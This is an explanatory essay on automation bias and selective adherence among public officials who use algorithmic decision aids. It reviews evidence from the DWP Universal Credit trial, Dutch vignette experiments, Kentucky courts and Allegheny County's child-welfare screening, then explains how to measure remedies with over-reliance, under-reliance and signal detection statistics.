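# Reducing automation bias and selective adherence in government decisions: possible remedies and how to test them

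## What are automation bias and selective adherence?

Public officials increasingly use software to help them decide individual cases. In a benefits office, for example, a statistical model may flag a claim as likely to contain an error. An official then has limited time to decide, using the flag and the claimant's file, whether the claim needs review. A *decision aid* is software that gives an official a score, flag or recommendation on a case but leaves the decision to the official. An *override* is a decision that departs from the aid's advice.

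Researchers worry about two patterns in how officials use such advice. *Automation bias* means following an automated system's advice despite evidence that it is wrong, or failing to look for such evidence. *Selective adherence* means following advice more often when it fits a stereotype or prior belief about the person concerned. Suppose a model flags a claim because the reported earnings do not match the tax record, but a payslip in the file explains the mismatch. An official who sends the claim to review anyway, or never opens the payslip, shows automation bias. An official who overrides the flag for one claimant but follows the same flag for another, because she associates the second claimant's group with fraud, shows selective adherence. The opposite of automation bias is *algorithm aversion*, which means rejecting an algorithm's advice when it is right.

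### The Universal Credit trial

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model that selects claims for checking in Universal Credit, the country's main means-tested benefit for people of working age. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the selected claims go to Targeted Case Review, a programme in which staff check whether the payment is right. Sarah Healey, the department's permanent secretary, described the model as a way to help officials prioritise cases. A spokesperson said a member of staff would always make the decision on a selected case.

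In October 2026 the department also told Parliament that it does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning to "refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). The two statements are compatible because DWP does not class the reviews as fraud investigations. The MP who asked the question had also requested referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic (the legal term for age, disability, race and similar grounds), but the answer did not include them. An outsider would need roughly those figures to begin looking for selective adherence.

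DWP's assurance makes clear who makes the decision, but not how much the model's selection influences that person. This influence matters a lot because most claims sent for review turn out to be correct. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reports in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, compared with the 24% that DWP had expected. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group that has criticised the trial, puts the share of reviews that find a payment error at 21%. Both figures describe the review programme and do not measure the new model's accuracy. At those rates, though, a reviewer who treated selection as proof of an error would be wrong about four times in five.

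The trial is one of several such projects. The National Audit Office counted one machine-learning model in use at DWP and four more in development or testing. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a classifier that assesses the risk in requests for an advance, which a new claimant can receive before the first regular payment. An official who wrongly accepts the classifier's warning may withhold money from someone who cannot pay the bills.

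### Four outcomes and two kinds of error

Advice can be correct or wrong, and the official can accept or reject it, which gives four outcomes.

| | Official accepts the advice | Official rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct | Right decision, with the aid's help | Under-reliance: the official discards good advice |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance: the aid's error becomes the official's | Right decision, through a justified override |

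The two error cells nearly match automation bias and algorithm aversion, but an error counts as automation bias only if evidence against the advice exists and is within the official's reach. If the model wrongly flags a claim and nothing in the file or the office's other records would reveal the mistake, an official who accepts the flag is not showing automation bias, and training her to think harder would not have helped.

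Wrong advice is also harder to define when the advice is a risk score. A score that gives a claim a 30% chance of containing an error isn't wrong just because the claim turns out to be sound. Advice can be clearly wrong only once the office has decided how much risk justifies a review, or once a researcher has built a case with a known answer, and most officials have neither a set threshold nor a known answer when they decide.

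Psychologists also distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. In an error of commission, the official acts on wrong advice, for instance by opening a review that nothing in the file justifies. In an error of omission, the official misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it, though she would have caught it without the aid. The four cells cover both types if the absence of a flag counts as advice that the claim is in order. But omission errors are hard to identify in a system that selects cases for review. If no official looks at the unflagged claims, an error the model misses is a failure of the system's design rather than automation bias, because no official made a decision that the aid could have biased.

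The philosophical article *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) divides the bias differently, into a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, people follow a cue (or the absence of one) without consulting readily accessible evidence that contradicts it, as when an official sends a flagged claim to review without opening the payslip. In the strong form, they know about the contrary evidence and follow the cue anyway, as when the official reads the payslip and still sends the claim to review. The article associates the weak form with negligence. It treats the strong form as an unwarranted transfer of trust that interferes with the official's duty to exercise her own judgement. The distinction seems just as important in practice, because putting the payslip next to the flag on the screen might cure the weak form but not the strong one.

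### Why officials defer to a machine

The simplest proposed cause is that relying on the flag saves effort. To check a flag, an official has to open the file, find the documents that bear on the discrepancy and weigh them. The flag supplies an answer before any of this begins. If the answer looks plausible, the official tends to stop searching and can miss a document that would have overturned it. Each correct flag makes the shortcut look better, since an official who skips the check reaches the same result as a colleague who does it. Heavy workloads, distractions and complicated tasks all make checking harder, and studies have linked each to automation bias.

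Relying on an aid can be reasonable. If it gives correct advice 95 times in 100 and a full check takes half an hour, an office might serve claimants better by accepting most flags and using the time elsewhere. Skipping the full check becomes hard to defend when contrary evidence is easy to find or when a mistake would seriously harm the claimant.

When an official has already read the payslip and still follows a flag that contradicts it, the more likely cause is that she believes the software is superior, since she has no reading left to save. If she thinks it draws on more data than she does, or makes fewer mistakes, she gives the flag more weight and explains the payslip away, perhaps by supposing that the model detected something she cannot see. She will find this difficult to rule out if the software gives no reasons. DWP holds that some of its model's selection criteria must remain confidential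 to protect the benefit system. The dispute there is over what claimants are told, but an official who did not know the criteria either would have the same difficulty.

People can also lose confidence in an algorithm, and they tend to do so faster after seeing it make a mistake than they would with a human who made the same mistake. This is one way algorithm aversion develops. Welfare officials have fewer chances to see such mistakes than pilots do. A pilot often finds out soon that an automated system was wrong, but an official who approves a claim may never learn whether it contained an error. Officials therefore get little feedback that would correct either excessive trust or excessive distrust.

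The third proposed cause is a reduced sense of responsibility. Stopping someone's benefit is unpleasant, especially if it turns out to be a mistake, and an official who uses a decision aid can come to see the decision as the machine's. She then feels less responsible for it and loses part of her motive for checking it. The engineer Mary Cummings called this a "moral buffer". In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 25,000 people of fraud, officials reportedly justified decisions by pointing to the algorithm. If this account is right, deference should be greatest where the moral judgements are hardest, which would put judges, police officers and welfare caseworkers among the people most at risk.

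### Why they defer more in some cases than in others

Researchers use motivated reasoning to explain why an official would follow a flag on one claimant but override the same flag on another, which none of these causes explains. Motivated reasoning is the tendency to accept information that fits one's existing beliefs and look for faults in information that doesn't.

The official starts with an expectation about a group, perhaps one she would deny holding. If the advice matches it, she treats the advice as confirmation. If the advice conflicts with it, she looks for a reason to reject the advice and usually finds one, such as an old record, a plausible letter or a good impression from a phone call. She can cite the data in the first case and professional judgement in the second, so she still believes she is objective. Each file looks defensible when a supervisor reads it alone, and the pattern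 appears only when someone compares many decisions across groups. The *adherence gap* is the difference between two groups of citizens in how often officials follow the same adverse advice.

Selective adherence is a bias in how officials use an algorithm's advice, so it can occur even when the advice is unbiased. Bias in the advice is a separate problem. The Administrative Fairness Lab says, for example, that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK. Where both biases exist, their effects multiply. If a model wrongly flagged foreign claimants twice as often as others, and officials followed those wrong flags one and a half times as often, foreign claimants would face three times the rate of unwarranted reviews.

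### Why the causes matter for remedies

Because the two biases have different causes, a remedy for one need not affect the other. In a hypothetical office, for example, officials follow 60% of the wrong adverse flags on claimants from group A and 40% of those on claimants from group B. The two groups receive equal numbers of wrong flags, so officials follow half of them overall, and the adherence gap is 20 percentage points. Management then warns all officials that the model makes mistakes.

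If the warning cuts acceptance of wrong flags by 15 points for both groups, officials accept 35% of them overall, which is an improvement, but the gap between the groups is still 20 points. The gap could also grow, because officials may use the warning as a reason to doubt the model mainly when it flags claimants they were already inclined to believe. If acceptance fell to 58% for group A and 22% for group B, officials would accept 40% of wrong flags, fewer than before the warning, but the gap would grow to 36 points. In either case, a general warning would probably also lead officials to reject more correct flags.

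A remedy can also reduce selective adherence without reducing automation bias. Hiding names and nationalities from officials might close the gap between groups, yet officials might still accept half of all wrong flags because hiding those details doesn't prompt them to check the payslip.

### Two tests under one name

Studies of automation bias measure two different things. Some give participants advice that the researchers know is wrong, along with evidence that would expose the error, and count how many participants follow the advice. Others give everyone the same advice but tell some participants that it comes from an algorithm and others that it comes from an equally qualified human expert. These studies measure the bias as the extra deference participants give the algorithm.

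These tests can give different results for the same people. If officials accepted 70% of wrong advice, whether it came from a machine or a person, the first test would show serious over-reliance, but the second would show no automation bias because it compares the two sources. A null result on the second test therefore offers little reassurance about wrongly flagged claimants, who suffer the same consequences whether officials defer to machines in particular or to advice in general.

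The two results also call for different remedies. If officials trust algorithms more than they trust competent people, telling them how often the algorithm fails might help. If they defer to any adviser, facts about algorithms seem irrelevant, and the remedy has to get them to look at the file.

### Changing the official or changing the setting

In 2024, public administration researchers proposed testing three remedies on political and bureaucratic decision-makers. The first is a lower workload, which should help if people defer to automation to save effort. There is some evidence that it can also reduce discriminatory decisions. The second is *pre-decisional accountability*, where officials know before they decide that they may have to justify the decision. This should prompt them to criticise their own reasoning, and it might also weaken the moral buffer by making it harder to regard the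 decision as the machine's. But it could backfire if "I followed the model" is the safest justification to give a superior. The third is training, for which psychologists had already reported mixed results.

Barbara Fasolo, Irene Scopelliti and Claire Heard divide such measures into two groups in their review of 100 experimental studies for the *Journal of Management*, summarised in HRreview's *Reducing organisational bias*. What they call debiasing changes the decision-maker, through training, warnings or feedback on past decisions. Choice architecture changes the setting in which people decide, for example by rearranging information, altering a default or describing the options differently. A lower workload also changes the official's circumstances, but it is not strictly choice architecture because it doesn't alter how the options are presented. Accountability is harder to place because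 the institution imposes it from outside, but it only works if it changes how the official thinks.

According to the review, debiasing works better early in a decision, while people are still gathering information, and in complex or unpredictable work where they can apply a general skill to different problems. It also suits workplaces where staff stay long enough to use what they have learned. Choice architecture works better late in the process, in routine and structured work, and in workplaces with high turnover. It also depends on staff trusting that whoever designed the setting means well by them.

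Choice architecture is difficult to apply to reviewing flagged benefit claims, even though the work is routine and the volume is large. According to the review, the approach works best where the optimal choice is clearly defined, but nobody knows in advance whether a particular flagged claim contains an error. A form with "no error" preselected would have matched about 80% of the claims that DWP reviewed in 2024–25, but would have steered officials towards missing the errors in the rest. Preselecting "error" instead would build in automation bias by encouraging officials to accept the flag.

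## How often do public officials show these biases?

Before an office pays for any of these measures, it needs to know how often its officials follow wrong advice, and whether they follow it more readily against some people than others. Psychologists have documented automation bias mostly among pilots and clinicians, who work with automated systems that are usually right. There is less evidence on public officials, and much of it suggests that they don't simply do what the computer says.

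### Do officials defer more to an algorithm than to an expert?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for both biases in three vignette experiments in the Netherlands. In these surveys, people decided invented cases whose details the researchers varied at random. The first two, in February and March 2020, surveyed 605 and 904 members of the public, and the third, in February 2021, surveyed 1,345 civil servants.

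Participants acted as board members of a fictional high school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. A table showed a personnel officer's short written evaluation of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that consultants had. Both groups were told that the scores were 95% accurate.

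The researchers made the scores conflict with the written evaluations. The three teachers scored 4, 6 and 8. One had a negative evaluation, one a mixed one and one a positive one, but the teacher who scored 4 never had the negative evaluation, and in some versions she had the positive one. A participant who dismissed her was therefore following the score against the written evidence. The researchers based the task on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithmic score despite a good record. Asking ordinary citizens to decide is fairly realistic, because Dutch school boards include parents and other volunteers.

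Across the two citizen experiments, 11.1% of participants followed the score when it came from an algorithm and 10.5% when it came from consultants, a difference that chance easily explains. About four in five instead dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

The researchers compare the two groups with an odds ratio, which is the odds of following the algorithm divided by the odds of following the consultants. The odds are the number of people who followed the advice divided by the number who didn't. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For the citizens it was 1.07, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 0.77 to 1.48. At the top of that range, about 15% of people would follow an algorithm where 10.5% would follow a consultant. The experiments therefore suggest that a large preference for algorithms is unlikely in this task,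 but they don't rule out a modest one.

Civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to follow the algorithm (4.8%) than to follow the consultants (8.6%), with an odds ratio of 0.54 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.83). They came from ministries, municipalities, water boards, the police and other public bodies, and had signed up to a panel that the government also uses for its own surveys. Their average age was 55, higher than that of Dutch civil servants in general, and a smaller share were women.

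The experiments measure any extra deference to the algorithm, but these percentages are not over-reliance rates. An over-reliance rate is the share of wrong advice that officials accept, and there is no way to tell whether the advice here was wrong because the teachers are invented. A participant who believed the 95% accuracy claim might reasonably have trusted the score over one personnel officer's opinion. In that case, the four in five who chose by the written evaluation could even have been showing algorithm aversion.

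The task also left out much of what is supposed to cause automation bias. Participants made a single decision, with no other cases waiting, and saw both pieces of evidence in one small table. A benefits official would have to search for that evidence herself. A low rate of following the score therefore suggests that people who have seen contrary evidence usually act on it, but it doesn't show how many officials would have looked for it.

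Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think officials might come to defer more to a system after long experience of it performing well, as pilots do. Their participants lacked that experience because each encountered the scoring system only once.

### Do people follow the score more readily against a minority?

The second citizen experiment also varied the surname of the teacher who scored 4. Some participants saw a typical Dutch surname, like those of the other two teachers. Others saw El Amrani, a surname common among Dutch citizens of Moroccan descent, who often face negative stereotypes in the Netherlands. The civil-servant experiment did the same. To test for selective adherence, the researchers analysed only participants of Dutch descent (792 citizens and 1,203 civil servants).

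The table gives the share of participants who dismissed the teacher with the lowest score. A positive gap means they followed the score more often when she had a Moroccan surname.

| Participants and source of the score | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname | Adherence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens, algorithm | 10.6% | 11.6% | +1.0 points |
| Citizens, human experts | 6.2% | 12.9% | +6.7 points |
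| Citizens, both sources | 8.6% | 12.3% | +3.7 points |
| Civil servants, algorithm | 5.9% | 2.7% | −3.2 points |
| Civil servants, human experts | 10.7% | 7.1% | −3.6 points |
| Civil servants, both sources | 8.3% | 5.0% | −3.3 points |

The citizens' overall gap of 3.7 percentage points, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat as evidence of selective adherence, is fragile evidence because it reflects only roughly 14 extra decisions. About 47 of 383 participants dismissed the teacher named El Amrani, and about 35 of 409 dismissed her counterpart with a Dutch name. If both groups had followed the score at the lower rate, about 33 people would have dismissed El Amrani.

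If the surname made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time (p = .083), which misses the usual 5% threshold. Before collecting data, the researchers had registered a prediction that the gap would go against the minority teacher, so they also report a one-sided test. This test counts only gaps in that direction and gives p = .042.

The researchers registered their prediction in advance, which indicates that they did not choose its direction after seeing the results. But a one-sided test makes sense only if a gap in the opposite direction would be no more interesting than no gap at all. A year later the civil servants showed such an opposite gap, and the researchers interpret it as a real reaction. It seems fairer to use a two-sided test for both results, which makes the citizens' gap suggestive rather than established. The citizens'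 gap also shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer significant when the researchers dropped participants who had not read the task properly. They attribute the loss of significance to the smaller sample.

The first row of the table matters most for an office that uses a decision aid, because it concerns an algorithm's advice. The gap in that row is one percentage point (about 22 of 189 participants versus 23 of 216). Nearly all of the citizens' overall gap comes from people who thought human experts had produced the score.

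The researchers found that the gap did not differ significantly between the two sources (p = .147), and they conclude that people adhere selectively to both kinds of advice. I am more cautious about that conclusion because failing to detect a difference between the two gaps doesn't show that they are equal, and the researchers acknowledge that this test had limited statistical power.

The figures are compatible with both equal gaps and selective adherence that occurs only when the advice comes from a person. They count against one prediction in the paper, that an algorithm would make selective adherence worse by making prejudice seem objective.

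The true gap may be larger than the measured one, because survey respondents often avoid appearing prejudiced and similar experiments have failed to detect discrimination that researchers had other grounds to expect. This makes a small positive result more believable, although nobody knows how much to correct for it.

Civil servants, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the low-scoring teacher when she had a Moroccan surname (odds ratio 0.57, p = .020). The pattern was similar for both sources of advice.

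### Did the childcare benefits scandal change the answers?

The researchers think the childcare benefits scandal, which peaked while they were preparing the civil-servant survey, best explains the reversal. The Dutch tax authority had used a learning algorithm to flag high-risk applications for childcare benefits, with nationality as one of the criteria. Employees then checked the flagged applications by hand. Many of the wrongly accused families had dual nationality, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Families went bankrupt or broke apart. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published its findings under the title "Unprecedented Injustice". The government resigned in mid-January 2021, and the survey opened on 2 February.

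A third of participants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, and many added criticism. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the experts, but the difference was not significant. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc infer that the scandal had made the other participants wary of algorithms and more alert to discrimination.

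This is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it. All the civil servants answered after the scandal, so there is no earlier group of civil servants to compare them with. The citizens who answered in 2020 are a poor substitute because they differed from the civil servants in occupation, age and how the researchers recruited them. The task also differed slightly, because the lowest-scoring teacher always had the best written evaluation in the civil servants' version. Comparing participants by their knowledge of public algorithms doesn't settle the question either, because that knowledge wasn't randomly assigned and people who follow such matters may have distrusted algorithms before the scandal. That comparison also concerns trust in algorithms and doesn't directly show how participants treated the two surnames.

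The researchers consider two other explanations. Professional training might make civil servants less prejudiced than the public, but they doubt this because other studies have found discrimination among trained officials. Civil servants might also have given the answers they thought looked best, especially on a panel linked to their employer. The researchers call this plausible but think a sincere reaction is more likely. These are hard to tell apart because a scandal about discrimination would make officials both more careful and more anxious to appear careful. Families with real applications would benefit only if officials actually became more careful.

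Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also present the scandal itself as an example of selective adherence. The Dutch data protection authority found discrimination both in the automated selection and in officials' individual investigations. But the paper doesn't report how often officials overrode equally serious flags on Dutch and foreign families, and without those figures we can't separate selective adherence from the algorithm's own bias.

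### Unequal adherence in American courts

Real decisions in Kentucky provide evidence of that kind. In 2011 the state required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. According to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's summary of a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, releases rose at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to override a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white defendant. A low score favours release, so this bias made black defendants less likely to benefit from the advice.

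Part of a statewide gap like this can arise without any judge treating similar defendants differently. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes another Kentucky study, by Alex Albright, which found two sources for the growing racial gap in detention. First, judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants, which is selective adherence. Second, judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often in general.

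A hypothetical example shows why the second source matters. Suppose judges in one county follow 80% of low scores and judges in another follow 50%, whatever the defendant's race. The first county has 80 white and 20 black defendants with low scores, and the second has 20 white and 80 black. Across both counties, judges would follow 74% of the low scores for white defendants and 56% of those for black defendants. This 18-point gap would still affect defendants, but training individual judges to treat races equally would not close it, because the judges already do so. Closing it would require more consistent practice between counties.

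Judges also see details that a score leaves out, so if those details differ between groups, some of the gap in court records may reflect them rather than race. Experiments avoid much of this problem. Ben Green and Yiling Chen gave members of the public details of arrests and asked them to predict whether each defendant would reoffend, with or without an algorithm's estimate. As Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report, participants relied on the algorithm more when it predicted high risk for a black defendant or low risk for a white one. This pattern is consistent with selective adherence, but the participants were not judges and their answers did not affect the defendants.

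But in one such experiment, by Nina Grgić-Hlača, Christoph Engel and Krishna Gummadi, participants didn't significantly change their predictions after seeing the algorithm's, even when the researchers told them how accurate the algorithm was or paid them for correct answers.

### Do officials notice when a score is wrong?

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how trained officials handled erroneous scores in real cases. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records about the family. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the screen marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

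The fault made some of the model's inputs wrongly appear as zero, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones shown on screen. They analysed 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool's introduction.

The workers plainly used the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the cases whose recalculated score called for a mandatory investigation, up from 58% before, although the overall rate of investigation stayed at about 45%. But they did not always follow the tool, and investigated only 66% of all cases marked as mandatory. Among the cases that the fault had wrongly marked as mandatory, they investigated 57% and overrode the flag in the other 43%, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

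The 57% is the closest figure in these studies to an over-reliance rate among officials, but it may be too high. A displayed score counted as "wrong" if it differed from the recalculated one, and a family with a lower recalculated score may still have needed a visit. It is also unclear how often workers would have investigated the same families without the flag. They investigated 45% of cases overall, and the faulty scores were often close to the correct ones. They would therefore probably have investigated many of these families anyway, and the flag's own influence could be quite small.

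Workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the score understated and about 30% of the others. The visits supported their judgement, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose risk was understated, compared with 15% of the rest. For overstated scores, a similar pattern appeared only in the highest band. This matters for benefits offices because a wrongly flagged claimant resembles a family whose risk the score overstates, while the most impressive result from Allegheny concerns understated risk.

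De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers may have done so well because they had heard the calls themselves, could look up the correct records in the county's database, and had learned to screen cases before the tool existed. The researchers could not vary any of these conditions, so they don't know which ones mattered. They also ask whether workers hired after the tool's introduction would do as well, and no office can assume that they would.

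The analysis found no sign that the tool widened racial disparities. After its introduction, investigations of high-scoring cases rose for both black and white children, and slightly more for white children. The rate of investigation in these cases also showed no relation to poverty in the family's neighbourhood. Because the analysis groups all high-scoring cases together, it could miss a disparity that exists only among cases with wrong scores. Still, it does not support the idea that officials everywhere adhere selectively.

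### When officials trust their own judgement

The Allegheny workers could correct a score because they had their own view of the case, but the same reliance on one's own judgement can also leave an official's mistakes uncorrected. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three invented emergencies: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each, officers had to choose between two places to cut off the suspects' escape, and a mock AI system recommended one of them. Officers interviewed beforehand had said, for example, that cash-machine robbers usually flee by the highway. The system sometimes recommended the location that fitted this kind of professional judgement and sometimes the other one.

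Across 294 decisions, officers rated advice that matched their own judgement about 0.4 points more trustworthy on a seven-point scale than advice that did not. They still gave the other advice an average rating between 4.7 and 5.0, above the midpoint. Explaining the recommendation made no significant difference to their trust.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow advice that confirms what they already think. They base this on two findings. Officers trusted advice more when it matched their own judgment, and those who trusted advice more were more likely to follow it. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the advice. If the estimates behind both findings are right, the added trust from a match would raise the odds by only about 10%. This figure assumes that trust caused officers to follow the advice, which the experiment did not test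 because it didn't vary trust directly.

The result involves a belief about escape routes, which may be well founded, rather than a belief about a person, so it isn't selective adherence in the strict sense. But it suggests that an officer who weighs advice against her experience is likely to notice mistakes that contradict that experience. If the system has learned a mistaken assumption she shares, she has no reason to object.

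Interviews suggest that officials often bring their own biases to their use of these tools. For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 children's services practitioners at four sites in the US and the UK. Nine combined a tool's output with their own judgement, five ignored it and one deferred to it, with two people in more than one group. Seven of the nine who combined the two showed biases of their own. When Snow described a child whom the tool rated as low risk, some practitioners said they would be more cautious if a similar case had gone wrong the week before. The sample is tiny, and practitioners at two of the sites were not yet using the tool in their everyday work.

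People are also bad at reporting their own automation bias. The one practitioner Snow classed as deferring to the tool had said its flags would not guide her decision. Snow then gave her a case in which a child had five flags but her own meetings with the child had raised no concerns, and she said she would investigate at once. Snow suspects this was caution rather than automation bias, because investigating is the safer choice in child protection. It would have been clearer evidence of automation bias if she had dropped a case against her own judgement because the score was low, but none of the 13 practitioners described doing that. A benefits reviewer may have a similar incentive to be cautious if her managers would blame her more for a missed error than for an unnecessary review.

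The researchers also disagree about what overrides mean. De-Arteaga and colleagues regard the Allegheny workers' overrides as a safeguard. Snow cites an evaluation in which workers did not comply with 39% of the county's mandatory flags, and warns that some of this may be algorithm aversion. The figures are consistent with both readings. Workers overrode 34% of all mandatory flags and 43% of the wrong ones, so they must have overridden somewhat less than 34% of the correct ones. Facts that the score didn't cover will have justified some of those overrides, while others will have discarded good advice.

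### What baseline would a remedy start from?

The evidence for each bias varies between groups. None of these studies showed that officials defer to algorithms more than to experts, and Dutch civil servants deferred more to experts. It is still largely unknown whether officials fail to look for contrary evidence, because the Dutch experiments showed it to them. The evidence for selective adherence is strongest for Kentucky judges and members of the American public. It is uncertain for Dutch citizens, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign of selective adherence in Allegheny County. Dutch civil servants did not show it either, but they were tested shortly after a scandal that may have changed their behaviour or only their answers.

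These differences affect what a trial of a remedy could show. Suppose a researcher used the teacher task to test a new warning on Dutch civil servants. Only about 5% of them follow the algorithm without a warning, so halving that rate would change two or three decisions in every hundred, and the researcher would need a very large sample to detect the effect. The adherence gap already favoured the minority teacher by 3.3 points, so a measure that made civil servants more lenient towards her would widen it.

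The evidence also predates most government use of AI assistants that write text. All of these studies involved a score, a flag or a simple recommendation, and their data end in 2021. An assistant that summarises a claimant's file might leave out a payslip that contradicts a flag. An official who read only the summary would then see less contrary evidence than the participants in the Dutch experiments did, and might accept wrong advice more often.

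A benefits office therefore can't use results from a Dutch survey or an American hotline as its baseline. Before introducing a remedy, it would have to measure how often its own reviewers accept wrong flags, how often they reject correct ones, and whether either rate differs between groups of claimants.

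## How can one tell whether a fix has worked?

An office that knows how often its officials accept correct and wrong advice can measure those rates again after introducing a remedy. It has to consider the rates together, because a remedy that stops officials from accepting wrong advice may also make them reject correct advice, and the new mistakes can outnumber the ones it prevents.

### The main measures

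Suppose an aid makes one of two recommendations on each claim, either to stop the payment or to continue it, and someone later establishes which was correct. Counting the four possible outcomes gives the main measures:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations
- Under-reliance rate = correct recommendations rejected ÷ all correct recommendations
- Final accuracy = (correct recommendations accepted + wrong recommendations rejected) ÷ all recommendations
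- Adherence gap = share of adverse recommendations followed for group X − share followed for group Y, in otherwise similar cases

The formula for final accuracy assumes only two options. If an official can also reduce a payment, she may be right to reject a recommendation to stop it but still choose the wrong alternative.

In a hypothetical office, a decision aid makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 800 are correct. The table shows how officials respond before any remedy and under each of two remedies.

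| | Before | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted (of 800) | 760 | 680 | 744 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 200) | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Over-reliance rate | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Under-reliance rate | 5% | 15% | 7% |
| Override rate | 10% | 22% | 15.6% |
| Right decisions (of 1,000) | 820 | 780 | 844 |

Under both fixes, officials reject 40 more wrong recommendations, so a manager who tracked only over-reliance would think that the fixes worked equally well. But under Fix A, officials also reject 80 more correct recommendations, so they make 40 fewer right decisions than before. They would do better to accept every recommendation, which would give 800 right decisions. Under Fix B, they reject only 16 more correct recommendations, so they make 24 more right decisions than before.

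Fix A fails because correct advice is four times as common as wrong advice in this office. Each percentage-point rise in the under-reliance rate loses eight right decisions, while each percentage-point fall in the over-reliance rate gains only two. A remedy that makes officials wary of an aid will backfire more easily when the aid is more accurate.

Researchers don't always measure both over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people accept AI advice when they should. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. Sixteen measured final accuracy, which would show that something had gone wrong under Fix A but not what the problem was.

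### Why the override rate is not enough

An office can calculate its override rate without knowing which recommendations were correct. That makes the rate tempting to use, but it also means nobody can judge the quality of decisions from it. In the invented office, an override rate of 10% means that officials override 100 recommendations. If all 100 were wrong, the officials make 900 right decisions. If all 100 were correct, they make only 700.

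Frequent overrides can be a misleading sign of independent judgment. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people in Germany and Austria judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI system that was correct for 75% of the cars. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of their decisions, but about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. The participants had some experience of buying or assessing used cars but were not professionals, so the two-thirds figure can't be used to estimate how often officials are wrong when they override.

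*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends combining correction rates with qualitative reviews of individual cases, and recording the reasons for rejections and the time staff spend on reviews. An override rate that is close to zero or changes suddenly is a good reason to read some of the case files.

### More discerning, or only more suspicious?

Fixes A and B have the same over-reliance rate but seem to work in different ways. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, makes the difference measurable. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying it to people who check an AI system's output for errors.

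The signal an official has to detect is an error in the advice. Rejecting wrong advice is a hit, and rejecting correct advice is a false alarm. The hit rate (H) is therefore 100% minus the over-reliance rate, and the false-alarm rate (FA) is the under-reliance rate.

The theory assumes that each recommendation strikes the official as more or less suspicious, and that she rejects it if her suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average, but some correct ones look suspicious too. *Sensitivity*, or d′, is the distance between the average suspicion that wrong and correct advice arouse, measured in units of their spread. It shows how well she can tell them apart. The *criterion*, or c, is the position of her threshold. A lower c means that she rejects advice on weaker evidence. The standard formulas, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to language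 models, are:

- d′ = z(H) − z(FA)
- c = −½ × [z(H) + z(FA)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Before any remedy, officials reject 30% of wrong advice and 5% of correct advice. Their d′ is therefore z(0.30) − z(0.05), which is −0.52 − (−1.64), or 1.12.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
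| Before | 30% | 5% | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Fix A | 50% | 15% | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Fix B | 50% | 7% | 1.48 | 0.74 |

Fix A halves the threshold but leaves officials no better at telling wrong advice from correct advice. If they had kept a d′ of exactly 1.12 and only lowered their threshold until they rejected half of the wrong advice, they would also have rejected 13% of the correct advice and made 795 right decisions. Fix B lowers the threshold too, but officials make more right decisions because it also makes them better at telling the two apart.

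With 1,000 independent recommendations before a remedy and 1,000 after it, the margin of error on a change in d′ would be about 0.3 either way. The fall under Fix A is well within that range, and the rise of 0.36 under Fix B only just exceeds it. The margin would be wider in a real office, where each official decides many of the cases and her decisions resemble one another.

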